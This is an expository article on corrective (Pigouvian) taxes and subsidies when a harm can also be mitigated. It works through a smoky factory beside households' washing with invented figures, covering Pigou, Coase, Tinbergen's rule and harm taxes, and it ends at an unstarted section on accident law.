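# Taxes and Subsidies for a Harm That Can Also Be Mitigated

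## External harm, corrective taxes and mitigation

An externality is a harm or benefit that an activity brings to people who take no part in it. For example, car exhaust harms people who live beside the road, while a well-kept front garden pleases people who walk past. The usual remedy in economics for a harmful externality is a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others. It is named after the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou (1877–1959).

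People can reduce many harms without doing less of the activity that causes them. A mill owner can fit a filter to a chimney, and a company that develops artificial intelligence can pay for research that makes its systems safer. Such efforts are called mitigation. Where mitigation is possible, a government has to consider both the amount of activity and the amount of mitigation, and a tax that corrects the amount of activity may do nothing to encourage mitigation.

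### A factory and the washing next door

Suppose a factory burns coal beside a row of houses where families hang their laundry outside. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) already called the smoky factory "the standard example".

The owner decides how many hours a week to run the furnaces. Each extra hour brings in money from the goods and costs him coal, wages and wear on the machines. He fills the best-paid orders first, so the early hours are very profitable and the later ones less so, and he stops at the hour that only just covers its costs. Soot from every hour lands on the sheets, and the families wash them again. They buy the soap and fuel and spend an afternoon washing, and none of that appears in the owner's accounts.

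The factory owner earns almost nothing from the last hour he runs, while the neighbours lose a substantial amount, so they would gain more than he would lose if he stopped an hour earlier. The same is true of each earlier hour, back to the one whose profit equals the cost of the washing it spoils. Any hours he runs past that one are too many. But the hours before it earn more than the damage they do, so shutting the factory to save the washing would also be wasteful.

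In economics, "marginal" refers to one more small unit, so marginal harm here is the extra harm that one more hour of smoke does to the neighbours. It can differ a good deal from the average harm per hour. A little soot may ruin a white sheet while a little more on a grey one changes nothing, or families may put up with a light haze and start rewashing only when it thickens. Dividing the year's total damage by the year's hours of smoke therefore doesn't generally give the marginal harm.

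If the government charges the owner a sum equal to the marginal harm for each hour, he stops, without being ordered to, at the hour whose profit just covers the charge, which is where he ought to stop. The effect on his hours is the same whether the money goes to the neighbours or to the treasury.

The tax should equal the marginal harm at the best outcome, which may differ from the marginal harm today. The two are equal if every hour does the same damage. But if the damage from an hour grows as the air gets dirtier, the last hour run today does more harm than the last hour would after the owner had cut back, and a flat charge at today's figure would make him cut back too far. To find the right rate, the government then needs some idea of the owner's profits as well as the neighbours' losses.

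### What Pigou proposed

Pigou proposed both taxes and subsidies, but only the tax kept his name. In the summary at the front of the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou (1920) wrote that governments could reduce gaps of this kind by "a judicious employment of taxes and bounties, and sometimes by direct coercion". Economists now call a bounty a subsidy. It is a government payment towards something that a person or firm does, which lowers its cost to them and so encourages more of it.

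He argued for both by distinguishing two measures of what an investment yields. The social net product includes everyone's gains and losses. The private net product (he called it the "trade" net product in 1920) includes only the investor's. Investors follow the private figure, so they invest too much where it exceeds the social figure and too little where it falls short.

In the fourth edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1932), Pigou listed many investments that people carry too far and many that they neglect. The first list includes a factory on a residential street, motor cars that wear out road surfaces, and the sale of alcohol, which adds to the cost of police and prisons. The second includes lighthouses, private parks that improve a city's air, lamps at house doors that also light the street, and scientific research, which he considered the most important case.

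Pigou also put smoke prevention on that second list. His passage about factory chimneys and the cost of washing clothes concerns "resources devoted to the prevention of smoke", a service the town receives but does not pay for. So although textbooks use the smoky factory to explain the tax, Pigou's chapter presents it chiefly as a case of too little mitigation. His later examples of taxes do not include one on smoke.

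Pigou took his figures for the damage from a departmental committee of 1920, which quoted an inquiry into the cost of weekly washing in working-class households. The inquiry compared Manchester, a smoky town, with Harrogate, a clean one, using 100 household statements from each. The Manchester households spent 7½ old pence a week more on fuel and washing materials. For the whole city of three quarters of a million people, this came to more than £290,000 a year, or a little under eight shillings a head, excluding the labour of washing. A 1912 study of Pittsburgh had estimated the cost of the smoke nuisance as a whole at about £4 a head. These totals give only a rough idea of what a city would gain if all its smoke vanished, since Manchester and Harrogate differed in more than smoke. To set a tax, one would need to know the harm from one more ton of coal, which the totals do not give.

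Pigou wrote that the state can close a gap by "extraordinary encouragements" or "extraordinary restraints", of which bounties and taxes are the most obvious forms. His examples of taxes include the special duties that nearly all countries levied on alcohol. Two other examples combine a charge on an activity with spending that makes up for its harm. Britain taxed petrol and motor-car licences and spent the proceeds on the roads that the cars wore out, and the economist Alfred Marshall had suggested that anyone who built a house in an already crowded district should have to contribute towards free playgrounds. Pigou thought the British motor taxes were a very incomplete application of the principle. In this passage he gave no rule for setting the charge or the amount of spending.

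His examples of bounties included grants for agricultural research and free advice to farmers. He also described a more extreme form of bounty, in which the government provides all the funds, as it did for town planning and the police. He reserved direct control for cases where taxes and bounties would not work. For example, he thought no set of payments to separate builders would produce a well-planned town. When even the first unit of an activity does net harm, as with selling by deception, a tax that still raises revenue cannot be a complete remedy, because it raises revenue only if some of the activity continues.

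Sources disagree about how far Pigou was recommending such policies. Econlib's short biography, *Arthur Cecil Pigou*, describes him as an advocate of both taxes and subsidies, and adds Coase's reply that neither is necessary when the people concerned can easily bargain. In *On Pigou's Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*, Aslanbeigui and Oakes argue that he should not be called an advocate of taxes on externalities at all. In their reading, he analysed policies case by case, attached conditions to each judgement, and left the choice to politicians.

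His own text gives them considerable support. In a later chapter, Pigou acknowledged that a gap between private and social gain makes only a "prima facie" case for intervention, and that one must also consider the government that would intervene. He warned that public authorities are "liable alike to ignorance, to sectional pressure and to personal corruption by private ...". He also believed that British government had improved greatly over the previous century, and that expert commissions could avoid much of this trouble. He seems to have made the case for both a tax and a subsidy while being wary of who would use them.

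### Who would pay for a filter

The factory owner can install a filter on his chimney. The filter costs money each year, but with it the factory dirties fewer sheets for each hour it runs.

The owner may have his own reason to buy the filter. Pigou noted that smoke-preventing equipment such as mechanical stokers used fuel more efficiently, and that ignorance and inertia had kept many firms from installing it even though they would have profited. He added that the general interest required firms to use the devices "beyond the point at which they 'pay'". Past that point, the owner spends more on the filter than he saves, but people nearby still benefit.

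Whether a tax encourages the factory owner to buy a filter depends on what is taxed. A tax on each hour of running gives him no new reason to buy one, because his bill is the same with or without it. If he is taxed on the soot that comes out of the chimney, a filter lowers his bill, and he may well buy one. Most people would call both of these pollution taxes, although only the tax on soot rewards mitigation.

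The neighbours can also protect themselves. A family that puts up a shelter over its own washing line pays for it and gets the whole benefit, so it will build one without a subsidy whenever clean sheets are worth more to it than the shelter costs. But a family that paid for the filter would clean the air for every house in the row and could not charge the others for it, so each family would do best to wait for someone else to pay.

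Clean air over the street is a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can easily shut others out of it. The classic example is the lighthouse, an example Pigou took from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who had observed that much of a lighthouse's benefit may go to ships from which nobody could conveniently collect a toll. Private buyers tend to supply too little of a public good, since each weighs the whole cost against only a share of the benefit. The government can instead subsidise the filter, buy it outright, or change the tax so that the owner wants it.

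The two decisions also affect each other. A good filter reduces the harm from each hour of running, so the factory should run longer and the right tax per hour is lower. A filter is also worth more at a factory that runs all week than at one that runs one day a week. A government that sets the tax before considering filters will probably have to change the tax later.

### First-best, second-best and the word "instrument"

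The standard for judging these policies is the first-best, which is the outcome with the highest total benefit after subtracting the external harm and the cost of mitigation, limited only by existing technology and resources. For the factory, it is the combination of operating hours and filter quality at which no change to either would add more benefit than cost. Some soot will usually remain, because removing the last of it would cost more than the damage it does to the neighbours' washing. The definition doesn't specify who pays or who gains, so the neighbours can still find a first-best outcome unfair.

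The second-best is the best outcome that a government can reach when some policy is missing or restricted. Suppose that inspectors can count the hours a furnace runs but cannot measure soot, and that the treasury has no money for filters. The first-best is the same as before, since neither chimneys nor sheets have changed, but the government cannot reach it. It must instead choose the hourly tax that does the most good on its own, which may still be much better than doing nothing. Pigou made a related point when he objected to measuring imperfect markets against "the best adjustment that economists in their studies can imagine", as though public authorities could be relied on to reach it.

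The word "instrument" can be confusing here because writers use it in two senses. Sometimes it means a physical way of reducing the harm, such as running the furnaces for fewer hours or fitting a filter, and sometimes it means a government policy meant to change how people behave, such as a tax, a subsidy or a regulation. The number of policies need not match the number of physical changes. A tax on measured soot can bring about both physical changes, since the owner can lower his tax bill by running the furnaces less or by filtering more, whereas a tax on hours affects only the hours. Several policies can also act on the same physical change, as when a government subsidises a filter that the law already requires.

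Having two ways to reduce a harm does not by itself prove that a government needs two policies. It is safest to use "instrument" only for a policy, and to call the physical changes "less of the activity" or "more mitigation".

Two questions remain. When does one tax bring about both the right amount of the activity and the right amount of mitigation? When it does not, as when mitigation is worthwhile but the tax gives nobody a reason to supply it, how should a government combine the tax with a second instrument, and how large should each be?

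## Why a tax on the activity alone falls short

Both questions are easier to answer with a small model of the factory. Let x be the amount of the activity, here the hours that the furnaces run each week. Let m be the amount of mitigation, here the share of the soot that a filter catches, so that m is 0 with no filter and 1 if the smoke comes out clean. B(x) is the private benefit, meaning what the owner earns from x hours after paying for coal, wages and machines. H(x, m) is the external harm to the neighbours, and C(m) is the cost of the filter. Total welfare is then

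W = B(x) − H(x, m) − C(m)

Tax payments don't appear in W, because the treasury receives whatever the owner pays. If the owner would do some filtering anyway, perhaps because it saves fuel, then m counts only the filtering beyond that amount. The model also treats the owner's benefit as the whole benefit of the activity, which is reasonable for a factory in a competitive market. But a monopolist already produces too little to keep the price up, and a tax could make matters worse.

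### The conditions for the best outcome

Suppose the factory runs slightly longer. The benefit rises at the rate B'(x), where the prime means "marginal", and the harm rises at the rate Hₓ, where the small x shows that the hours are changing and the filter is not. At the best number of hours the two rates are equal:

B'(x) = Hₓ

The same reasoning applies to the filter. Catching a little more soot adds C'(m) to the cost and changes the harm by Hₘ, which is a negative number because filtering reduces harm. At the best amount of filtering, the last bit costs exactly as much as the harm it prevents:

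C'(m) = −Hₘ

Suppose the government charges the owner t for each hour. If he also has to pay for any filter, he is left with B(x) − tx − C(m). He runs the furnaces until B'(x) = t, so the government can get the hours right by setting t equal to Hₓ. But m appears only in C(m), so a filter only adds to his costs and he buys none, leaving m at zero. A higher t makes him run fewer hours but still gives him no reason to filter. Any charge that depends only on the hours has the same defect, even one that climbs steeply after the fiftieth hour.

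Plott (1966), in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, complained that economists writing about smoky factories often put the corrective tax on the factory's product, even where the smoke came from the fuel it burned. He called this "fundamentally incorrect" except under rather restrictive conditions, and argued for a tax on the smoke itself or, in some cases, on the fuel.

Many real taxes also fail to reward mitigation. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001), in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*, give the example of petrol taxes, which may lead people to drive less but give them no reason to fit pollution-control equipment. The United States taxed the chemical feedstocks associated with contaminated sites, and a firm that took more care to avoid spills paid just as much per ton. Officials calculated some European charges, nominally on water pollution, from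 an assumed industry-wide rate of effluent per unit of output, so a factory that cleaned up its own waste water paid no less.

### A worked example

Suppose the weekly figures for the factory, in pounds, are as follows. The numbers are invented.

B = 100x − x²/2

H = 60x(1 − m)

C = 4,800m²

The first hour brings the owner nearly £100, each further hour brings £1 less than the one before, and the hundredth brings almost nothing. Without a filter, every hour does £60 of harm. Each further tenth of the soot costs more to catch, from £48 a week for the first tenth to £912 for the last. Since the owner won't buy the filter, a public body does.

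The four marginal quantities are B'(x) = 100 − x, Hₓ = 60(1 − m), C'(m) = 9,600m and −Hₘ = 60x.

With no policy, the owner runs the furnaces until another hour would earn him nothing, at x = 100. His benefit is 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000 and the harm to the neighbours is 60 × 100 = 6,000, so welfare is −1,000.

Without a filter, each hour does £60 of harm, so the government sets the tax at £60 an hour. The owner stops where 100 − x = 60, at x = 40 hours. The benefit is 4,000 − 800 = £3,200 and the harm is £2,400, so welfare is £800. No other tax rate gives higher welfare, because without a filter welfare is 40x − x²/2, which peaks at 40 hours.

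If the public body buys a filter and there is no tax, the owner still runs for 100 hours. The best filter satisfies 9,600m = 60 × 100, so m = 0.625. The harm falls to 6,000 × 0.375 = 2,250 and the filter costs 4,800 × 0.625² = 1,875. Welfare is 5,000 − 2,250 − 1,875 = 875.

With both policies, both conditions have to hold together:

100 − x = 60(1 − m)

9,600m = 60x

The equation for the filter gives m = x/160. Substituting this into the equation for the hours gives 100 − x = 60 − 0.375x, so x = 64 and m = 0.4. The tax is 60 × 0.6 = 36 an hour, less than before because each hour now does less harm. The benefit is 6,400 − 2,048 = 4,352, the harm is 60 × 64 × 0.6 = 2,304, and the filter costs 4,800 × 0.16 = 768, so welfare is 4,352 − 2,304 − 768 = 1,280.

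| Policy | Tax per hour | Hours (x) | Mitigation (m) | Benefit | Harm | Cost of mitigation | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Tax only | 60 | 40 | 0 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 0 | 800 |
| Mitigation only | 0 | 100 | 0.625 | 5,000 | 2,250 | 1,875 | 875 |
| Both | 36 | 64 | 0.4 | 4,352 | 2,304 | 768 | 1,280 |

The best tax on hours leaves welfare 480 short of the first-best. With the rate still at 60 and the factory running 40 hours, the public body could close most of that gap by spending £300 on a filter that catches a quarter of the soot. This would spare the neighbours £600 of harm and raise welfare from 800 to 1,100. The other 180 comes from letting the factory run longer once its smoke is cleaner, and from improving the filter to suit the longer hours.

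The tax alone still takes welfare from −1,000 to 800, about four-fifths of the way to 1,280. The share could be much smaller for other harms. Fullerton and colleagues modelled an economy in which producers of a dirty good can replace polluting inputs with labour, and compared a small tax on the good with a small tax on its emissions. Starting from no environmental taxes, the emissions tax raised welfare by more than twice as much. The gap widened sharply when they assumed that producers could switch away from polluting inputs more easily, though they acknowledged that there was little evidence on how easy this is. Their comparison covers only small taxes introduced where there were none, so it doesn't show what share of the total gain a well-set tax on the good would achieve.

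Fullerton and colleagues found that a tax on output need not be low just because it is badly aimed. If it is the only tax available, its best rate is still based on the damage per unit of output, and they note in a footnote that this damage is higher when firms have done nothing to clean up. (In their model the best rate is somewhat below the full damage, but this is because the government already taxes wages, not because the tax is badly aimed.) Likewise, in the example, the best rate is 60 without the filter and 36 with it.

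### What "cheaper" has to mean

Whether mitigation is cheaper than cutting back on the activity, as its supporters often argue, depends on how far the activity has already fallen.

At the tax-only optimum, the last hour that the owner gave up was worth £60 to him and would have cost the neighbours £60. Cutting back therefore costs £1 for every £1 of harm avoided. This holds for any curves, because the best tax makes B'(x) equal to Hₓ. So mitigation is cheaper than a further cut if the first bit of it avoids £1 of harm for less than £1. In symbols, with both sides measured at the tax-only optimum:

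C'(0) < −Hₘ

In the example, the right-hand side is 60 × 40 = 2,400, which is the price for a whole unit of m. Since m runs from 0 to 1, a filter that catches one per cent of the soot spares the neighbours £24 a week. The filter costs 48 pence, so it is worth buying.

This condition is much weaker than requiring mitigation to be cheaper overall. Suppose the filter costs 7,800m² instead. Starting from 100 hours a week, halving the harm by running fewer hours would cost the owner £1,250 in lost profit, while halving it with a filter would cost £1,950. The filter is more expensive for any other share of the harm too, because cutting hours costs 5,000 times the square of the share removed, while filtering costs 7,800 times the square. A government limited to one policy should choose the tax, which gives welfare of 800, against about 154 for the filter. Yet the first-best still includes a filter,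 which catches a fifth of the soot. The factory then runs 52 hours at a tax of 48, and welfare is 1,040.

This happens because cutting hours and filtering both cost almost nothing at first and become more expensive with use. By the time the tax has brought the factory down to 40 hours, further cuts are no longer cheap, but nobody has yet bought the cheap part of the filter.

### When only one of the two is worth having

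If even the first bit of filtering costs more than the harm it prevents, and the cost of further filtering rises steeply enough, the tax alone achieves the first-best. Suppose the filter costs 2,500m + 4,800m². Catching the first one per cent of the soot then costs a little over £25 but, at 40 hours a week, spares the neighbours only £24 of harm. The best policy is a tax of 60 with no filter, which gives the highest possible welfare, 800. The tax still gives nobody a reason to filter, but no filtering is worth paying for. Adding any amount over 2,400m to the original cost of 4,800m² gives the same result.

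The result of this test depends on the number of hours the factory runs. At an untaxed factory running 100 hours, the same one per cent would spare the neighbours £60, so a £25 filter would be worth buying if the government could not tax the hours. Once the tax is in place, the factory runs for fewer hours, and the filter costs more than the harm it prevents.

At the other extreme, mitigation can be so cheap that it should end the harm completely. Suppose the filter costs only 2,400m². At 100 hours a week, catching the last one per cent of the soot costs about £48 and spares the neighbours £60, so the public body should have all of it caught (m = 1). An extra hour then does no harm, so the right tax is zero and the owner can run all 100 hours he wants. Welfare is 5,000 − 2,400 = 2,600. Somebody still has to pay for the filter, because the owner has no more reason to buy it than before.

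The tax falls to zero only if the filter catches everything. If the best amount of filtering leaves some soot in the air, each hour still does some harm and the government should charge for it, no matter how cheap the filter is.

### Tinbergen's rule

Economists often use a rule of thumb from Jan Tinbergen's *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) to decide how many policies a government needs. A government that wants to hit several independent targets needs an equal number of independent instruments. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics gives the example of a government with targets for both unemployment and inflation, which needs at least two instruments, such as taxes and monetary policy.

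The rule comes from counting equations. Economists usually take a government's policies as known and work out what happens to the economy. Tinbergen (1952) explained in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* that policy-makers work in the opposite direction, choosing the results they want and solving for the policy settings that would produce them. The policy settings are therefore the unknowns, and for a solution there should be as many equations as unknowns.

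For the factory, let t be the tax per hour and g the amount of filtering that the public body buys. The equations are

x = 100 − t

m = g

To reach x = 64 and m = 0.4, the government sets t = 36 and g = 0.4. If it cannot buy filters, m = 0 at any tax rate.

Having as many instruments as targets is necessary but not sufficient, because the instruments might be "unable to generate separate effects" (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011, *The theory of economic policy*). Suppose the government adds a licence fee of f for each hour that a furnace burns. It now has two instruments for its two targets, but the equations are x = 100 − t − f and m = 0. The fee has the same effect as the tax, and the factory still has no filter. To rule this out, the instruments must be linearly independent, which means that no combination of the others can reproduce any one instrument's effects.

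It is also easy to overlook a target. Spulber (1985) studied an industry that firms can enter and leave, where the government has to consider both the number of firms and their size. A tax on output combined with a fixed payment may get both right. But firms still choose the wrong mix of inputs and do the wrong amount of cleaning up, so the two instruments miss a third target.

Counting can also lead to more policies than necessary, because under the right conditions a single tax on the soot itself corrects both the hours and the filtering.

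Tinbergen's rule is about hitting fixed targets, and it can mislead a government that has too few instruments. If officials insisted on 64 hours a week because that is the first-best figure, but had no money for filters, they would set the tax at 36. The benefit would be 4,352, the harm 3,840 and welfare 512, well below the 800 they could get by raising the tax to 60. Acocella and colleagues credit the Dutch economist Henri Theil with a way round this problem, which is for the government to maximize a single overall measure even if it cannot hit every target. The tax of 60 comes from maximizing W in this way.

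The rule also assumes that people respond to each policy in a fixed way. The American economist Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that people form expectations about policy and adjust to them, so the equations can change. An owner who would have bought a modest filter to save fuel may put it off if he expects the public body to buy him a better one next year. Acocella and colleagues think that such reactions generally weaken a policy without cancelling it. Counting instruments is therefore a good first check, but knowing whether a set of policies will work requires looking at what each one changes.

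### When the curves have the wrong shape

Setting B'(x) = Hₓ and C'(m) = −Hₘ finds a peak of welfare, W, where small changes in x or m no longer help. This peak is certain to be the best outcome only if W has no other peaks. Economists usually rule out separate peaks by assuming that W is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph.

The example passes this test, though not by a huge margin. For any given filter, the best number of hours is x = 40 + 60m. Putting that into W gives

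W = 800 + 2,400m + 1,800m² − 4,800m²

or 800 + 2,400m − 3,000m², which has a single peak of 1,280 at m = 0.4. The 1,800m² is there because hours and filtering make each other more valuable. The cost of filtering has to rise fast enough to outweigh this. If the 4,800 were less than 1,800, the curve would bend upwards and have no peak between the two ends.

Suppose the filter costs 2,600m + 1,000m². At the tax-only optimum, catching the first one per cent of the soot costs about £26 and spares the neighbours £24, so by the test above mitigation isn't worth starting. But a perfect filter would cost £3,600 and let the factory run 100 hours without harming anyone, for welfare of 1,400, far more than the 800 at the tax-only optimum. A government that tried a slightly better filter and gave up because it cost more than it saved would never discover this.

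Set-up costs cause the same problem and are probably more common. If the public body must first spend £300 a week on a building to house the original filter, the first bit of filtering looks very expensive. The full plan, with a tax of 36 and m = 0.4, still gives 1,280 − 300 = 980, which beats the tax alone. It stays ahead as long as the building costs less than £480 a week.

A tax based on marginal harm can also fail when the harm is severe. Baumol and Oates show in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* that a strong enough harmful externality destroys concavity, so society may have to choose among several local peaks. In the washing example, once the air is bad enough, the families dry everything indoors, and more soot does their sheets no further damage. The best outcome might be a fairly clean street with washing lines or a filthy one without them, and either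 could be better than anything in between. If the street is already filthy, officials who measure the marginal harm to the washing will get zero and conclude that no tax is needed, even if the clean street would be much better.

None of this gives the owner a reason to buy a filter, so a tax on hours still leaves m at zero. Without concavity, the government can't reliably judge mitigation by its first unit. It has to calculate total welfare for each complete plan, including plans very different from its current one, and compare the totals.

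## When a single tax is enough

The factory owner would compare complete plans himself if he had to pay for the harm. Suppose the government stops counting his hours and charges him £1 for every £1 of damage to the neighbours' washing. He also pays for any filter, so he is left with

B(x) − H(x, m) − C(m)

This equals total welfare, W, so anything that makes him better off raises W by the same amount. He chooses x = 64 and m = 0.4 without any help from the public body. He earns 4,352, pays 2,304 in tax and 768 for the filter, and keeps 1,280.

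This kind of charge is a harm tax. In this example, a tax on soot would work equally well, because each hour's worth of soot that escapes the filter does £60 of damage.

Officials need to know less to set a harm tax than to set a tax on hours. They need to know only the harm, whereas to arrive at £36 an hour they also had to know the owner's profits and the cost of filters. If a new design cut the cost of filtering from 4,800m² to 2,400m², the owner would catch all the soot and run for 100 hours, and officials would not have to revise the tax. He would also find the perfect filter at 2,600m + 1,000m², because he would lose money by missing it.

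If each additional ton of soot does more damage than the last, the owner should pay more tax on the second ton than on the first. Following Martin Weitzman's 1974 work, some economists came to believe that a limit on quantity can beat a tax when officials are unsure what pollution control costs. Kaplow and Shavell reply that one argument for that view works only if the government must charge a single fixed rate even though harm is not proportional to pollution. A tax that matches the harm at every level of pollution does better than the limit.

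The harm tax also gives the owner the right incentive to stay open or close. Suppose the factory has fixed costs of £2,000 a week, which the figures so far leave out. The best the owner can then do under the tax is lose £720 a week, so he closes, as he should. If the government instead pays him £1 for every £1 by which he reduces the harm below its original £6,000, he chooses the same 64 hours and the same filter, but he makes £5,280 a week and stays open. Cropper and Oates (1992) note in *Environmental Economics* that such subsidies attract firms into a polluting industry and could even increase total pollution. The number of firms will be right only if each firm pays the whole cost of its emissions.

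### Four conditions and how each can fail

The harm tax reaches the first-best if

1. the tax falls on the harm and not on the activity;
2. the taxpayer can carry out the mitigation;
3. the taxpayer receives its whole benefit, through a lower tax bill;
4. the government can measure the harm and collect the tax.

The model still assumes a competitive market, but this assumption may matter little in practice. Cropper and Oates report estimates by Oates and Diana Strassmann (1984) that the gains from less pollution typically far outweigh the losses from reduced output, even where firms have market power.

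A tax of £36 an hour fails the first condition, so nobody fits a filter. It would pass only if the harm from each hour were fixed, because taxing hours would then be equivalent to taxing soot. Even a tax on soot can be too narrow. Freeman (1984), in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, points out that a firm may be able to scrub a substance from its exhaust gas and discharge it into a river, or bury it as sludge. If only the smoke is taxed, the owner may pollute the water instead. Each place the waste can go needs its own tax rate, based on the damage the waste does there.

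The second condition fails if, for example, the owner rents the building and only his landlord may alter the chimney. Without a filter, he runs the furnaces for 40 hours a week and has £800 left after paying the harm tax. With a filter that catches 40 per cent of the soot, he would run them for 64 hours and have £2,048 left. He could therefore offer the landlord up to £1,248 a week in extra rent for a filter that costs £768, and they will probably reach a deal. The condition matters mainly when the taxpayer and whoever can mitigate the harm cannot make a deal, perhaps because there are too many of them or they have never met.

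The third condition fails if, for example, a workshop next door sends its smoke up the same chimney. Say the workshop produces as much soot each week as the furnaces do in 40 hours, and pays the harm tax on its share. A better filter now lowers two tax bills, but the factory owner considers only his own, so he still chooses 64 hours and m = 0.4. Total welfare would be £480 a week higher at the first-best, which is 88 hours and m = 0.8. Raising his tax rate doesn't solve this, because he would buy the m = 0.8 filter only at a rate of about £1.45 per £1 of harm, and at that rate he would ​run the furnaces for less than 88 hours. With that filter, he would run them for 88 hours only at the original rate of £1. Safety research that any firm can copy is the extreme case, because its benefit is spread over a whole industry.

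### When the victims can protect themselves

Sometimes the victims are best placed to mitigate the harm. Freeman's examples include householders who insulate their homes against aircraft noise and gardeners who spread lime to counter acid rain.

Suppose 100 families live beside the factory, and each can put a shelter over its own washing line. There is no filter, and m is now the share of the soot that the shelters keep off. A shelter costs each family 48m² a week, so together they pay 4,800m², the same as the filter. Each hour of smoke costs a family 60 pence if its line is unprotected. The family improves its shelter until the last bit costs as much as it saves:

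96m = 0.6x

This gives m = x/160, which is also the equation for the best filter. If the government taxes the owner £36 an hour, he runs for 64 hours, the families choose m = 0.4, and welfare is 1,280. The tax on the activity gives nobody a new reason to mitigate, but it is enough on its own here because the families already have one. Cropper and Oates obtain the same result in a general model of pollution. In a footnote, they make an exception for a defence that also protects other people.

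Defences do change the right tax rate. If officials charge £60 an hour because that is the damage smoke does to an unprotected line, the owner runs for only 40 hours, the families build smaller shelters (m = 0.25), and welfare is 1,100. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* quotes the economist Bruce Yandle making the same point about a polluted river. Someone living downstream would suffer $10,000 of damage by staying but can avoid it by moving for $5,000. The tax should reflect the $5,000, but the $10,000 is easier to estimate, and a tax based on it makes the river too clean.

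What victims spend on defence is also the wrong measure of the harm. *Averting Expenditure and the Cost of Pollution* (Courant and Porter, 1981) models how this spending relates to what people would pay for a cleaner environment. In the washing example, at 64 hours, a family spends £7.68 a week on its shelter and still loses £23.04 in dirty sheets, so it would pay up to £30.72 to be rid of the smoke.

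If the owner has to reimburse the families for every dirty sheet, the families have no reason to spend anything on shelters. He then owes £60 an hour and runs for 40 hours, and welfare falls to 800, the same as with a tax and no mitigation. If it seems unfair to leave the victims with the damage, the government can pay them a fixed sum. The tax of 36 raises £2,304 a week, enough to give each family £23.04, which equals the damage it still suffers. This does no harm as long as the payment stays the same when a family's losses rise or fall.

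Economists at first disagreed about whether a single tax is enough. In their 1975 textbook on environmental policy, William Baumol and Wallace Oates argued that victims need compensation when one person's exposure leaves less for everyone else. Acid rain is an example, since sulphur that lands on one field cannot land on another. Freeman replied that the answer depends on whether victims can choose, at no cost, how much of the harmful substance they receive. If they can, a payment may persuade them to accept the right amount. A farmer can't choose how much sulphur falls on his field, so paying him for it serves no purpose except fairness. He can choose how much lime to spread, but he already has enough reason to do that without being paid.

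A harder problem arises when both sides can mitigate. Cropper and Oates cite Hirofumi Shibata and Steven Winrich (1983), along with Oates (1983), in *The Regulation of Externalities*, for the finding that pollution control by the source and defences by the victims can interact to create several separate peaks of welfare. Suppose a perfect filter costs £3,000 a week and perfect shelters for the whole street cost £2,000, with no half-measures available. Shelters alone give welfare of 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000, and the filter alone gives 2,000. Under a harm tax, either plan can last. If the shelters are built first, the smoke does no damage, so the owner pays no tax and has no reason to fit a filter. If he fits the filter first, the families have clean air and no reason to build shelters, so the street is stuck with the plan that is worse by £1,000 a week. The tax gives each side the right incentive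 given what the other has done, but that does not always lead them to the best plan.

### Coase's objection and Baumol's reply

Coase's case against Pigou's followers rests on the fact that both sides can act. The usual remedies for the smoky factory were to make the owner liable for the damage, tax him, or move him out of residential districts. Coase argued that their results are "not necessarily, or even usually, desirable". He pointed out that the problem is reciprocal, since sparing the neighbours means harming the owner. He therefore asked which harm is more serious, whereas the economists who proposed these remedies asked how to restrain the factory.

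Suppose, in the example, that shelters for the whole street cost only 2,400m². With no tax, the owner runs for 100 hours, the families protect their washing completely, and welfare is 2,600, the same as with a filter at that price. If the government taxes him £60 an hour, he cuts back to 40 hours, the families keep off half the soot, and welfare falls to 1,400.

Coase also argued that the two sides could settle the matter themselves if bargaining cost nothing. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, illustrates this with a railway that damages a farmer's crops. The railway and the farmer agree on one train a day and one planted field, for a total gain of $190, whichever of them has the legal right. The right affects only how they divide the gain. Likewise, the factory owner and the 100 families would agree on 64 hours and m = 0.4 without a tax.

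A corrective tax can then do damage, because the parties keep bargaining after the government has imposed it. Buchanan and Stubblebine raised this problem in *Externality* (1962), and Ralph Turvey made a similar point in 1963. With the tax at 36, the owner stops at 64 hours, where the last hour earns him nothing after tax but still costs the families £36. They would pay him a few pounds to give up that hour, and he would accept. Both sides gain because the lost tax revenue falls on the treasury, which has no part in the deal. If bargaining cost nothing, they would continue down to 6.4 hours a week, and welfare would fall to about 243. Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that where people can still bargain, a corrective tax should fall on both sides.

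They also separated external harms that need correcting from those that don't. A harm is worth correcting only if the victims would gain more from a change than the person causing it would lose. At the first-best, the last hour of smoke still does £36 of damage, but it also earns the owner £36, so no bargain could improve on it. That the neighbours still complain isn't by itself evidence that the tax is too low.

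Cropper and Oates think the bargaining argument has limited relevance to most serious pollution, because it involves so many polluters or victims that negotiating would cost too much. This seems right for a city's air, though less so for one factory and a short row of houses. But the point about cheap shelters doesn't depend on bargaining, so it needs a separate answer.

*On Taxation and the Control of Externalities* (Baumol, 1972) defends Pigou's approach as valid in principle, provided that the tax equals the marginal harm at the best outcome. With shelters at 2,400m², the best outcome has every washing line under cover, so the right tax is zero. Baumol's rule already allows for the families' best response, so Coase's objection applies instead to a tax based on the wrong measure of harm, such as the damage the smoke would do if nobody used shelters.

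But the rule is hard to apply. Baumol himself wrote that "we do not know how to estimate the magnitudes of the social costs", partly because so much of the cost of pollution is psychological.

Officials could start by charging for the current marginal harm and revise the rate as people adjust. This works with the original shelters. Without a tax, the factory runs for 100 hours, the families keep off 62.5 per cent of the soot, and the last hour does £22.50 of harm. If the government charges that much per hour, the owner cuts back, the families let their shelters shrink, and the marginal harm rises to about £31. The next rate brings it to about £34, and with further revisions it approaches £36. Cropper and Oates warn that this method does not always lead to the best outcome. Where welfare has several peaks, the method may well settle on one that isn't the highest.

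### Care and activity in accident law

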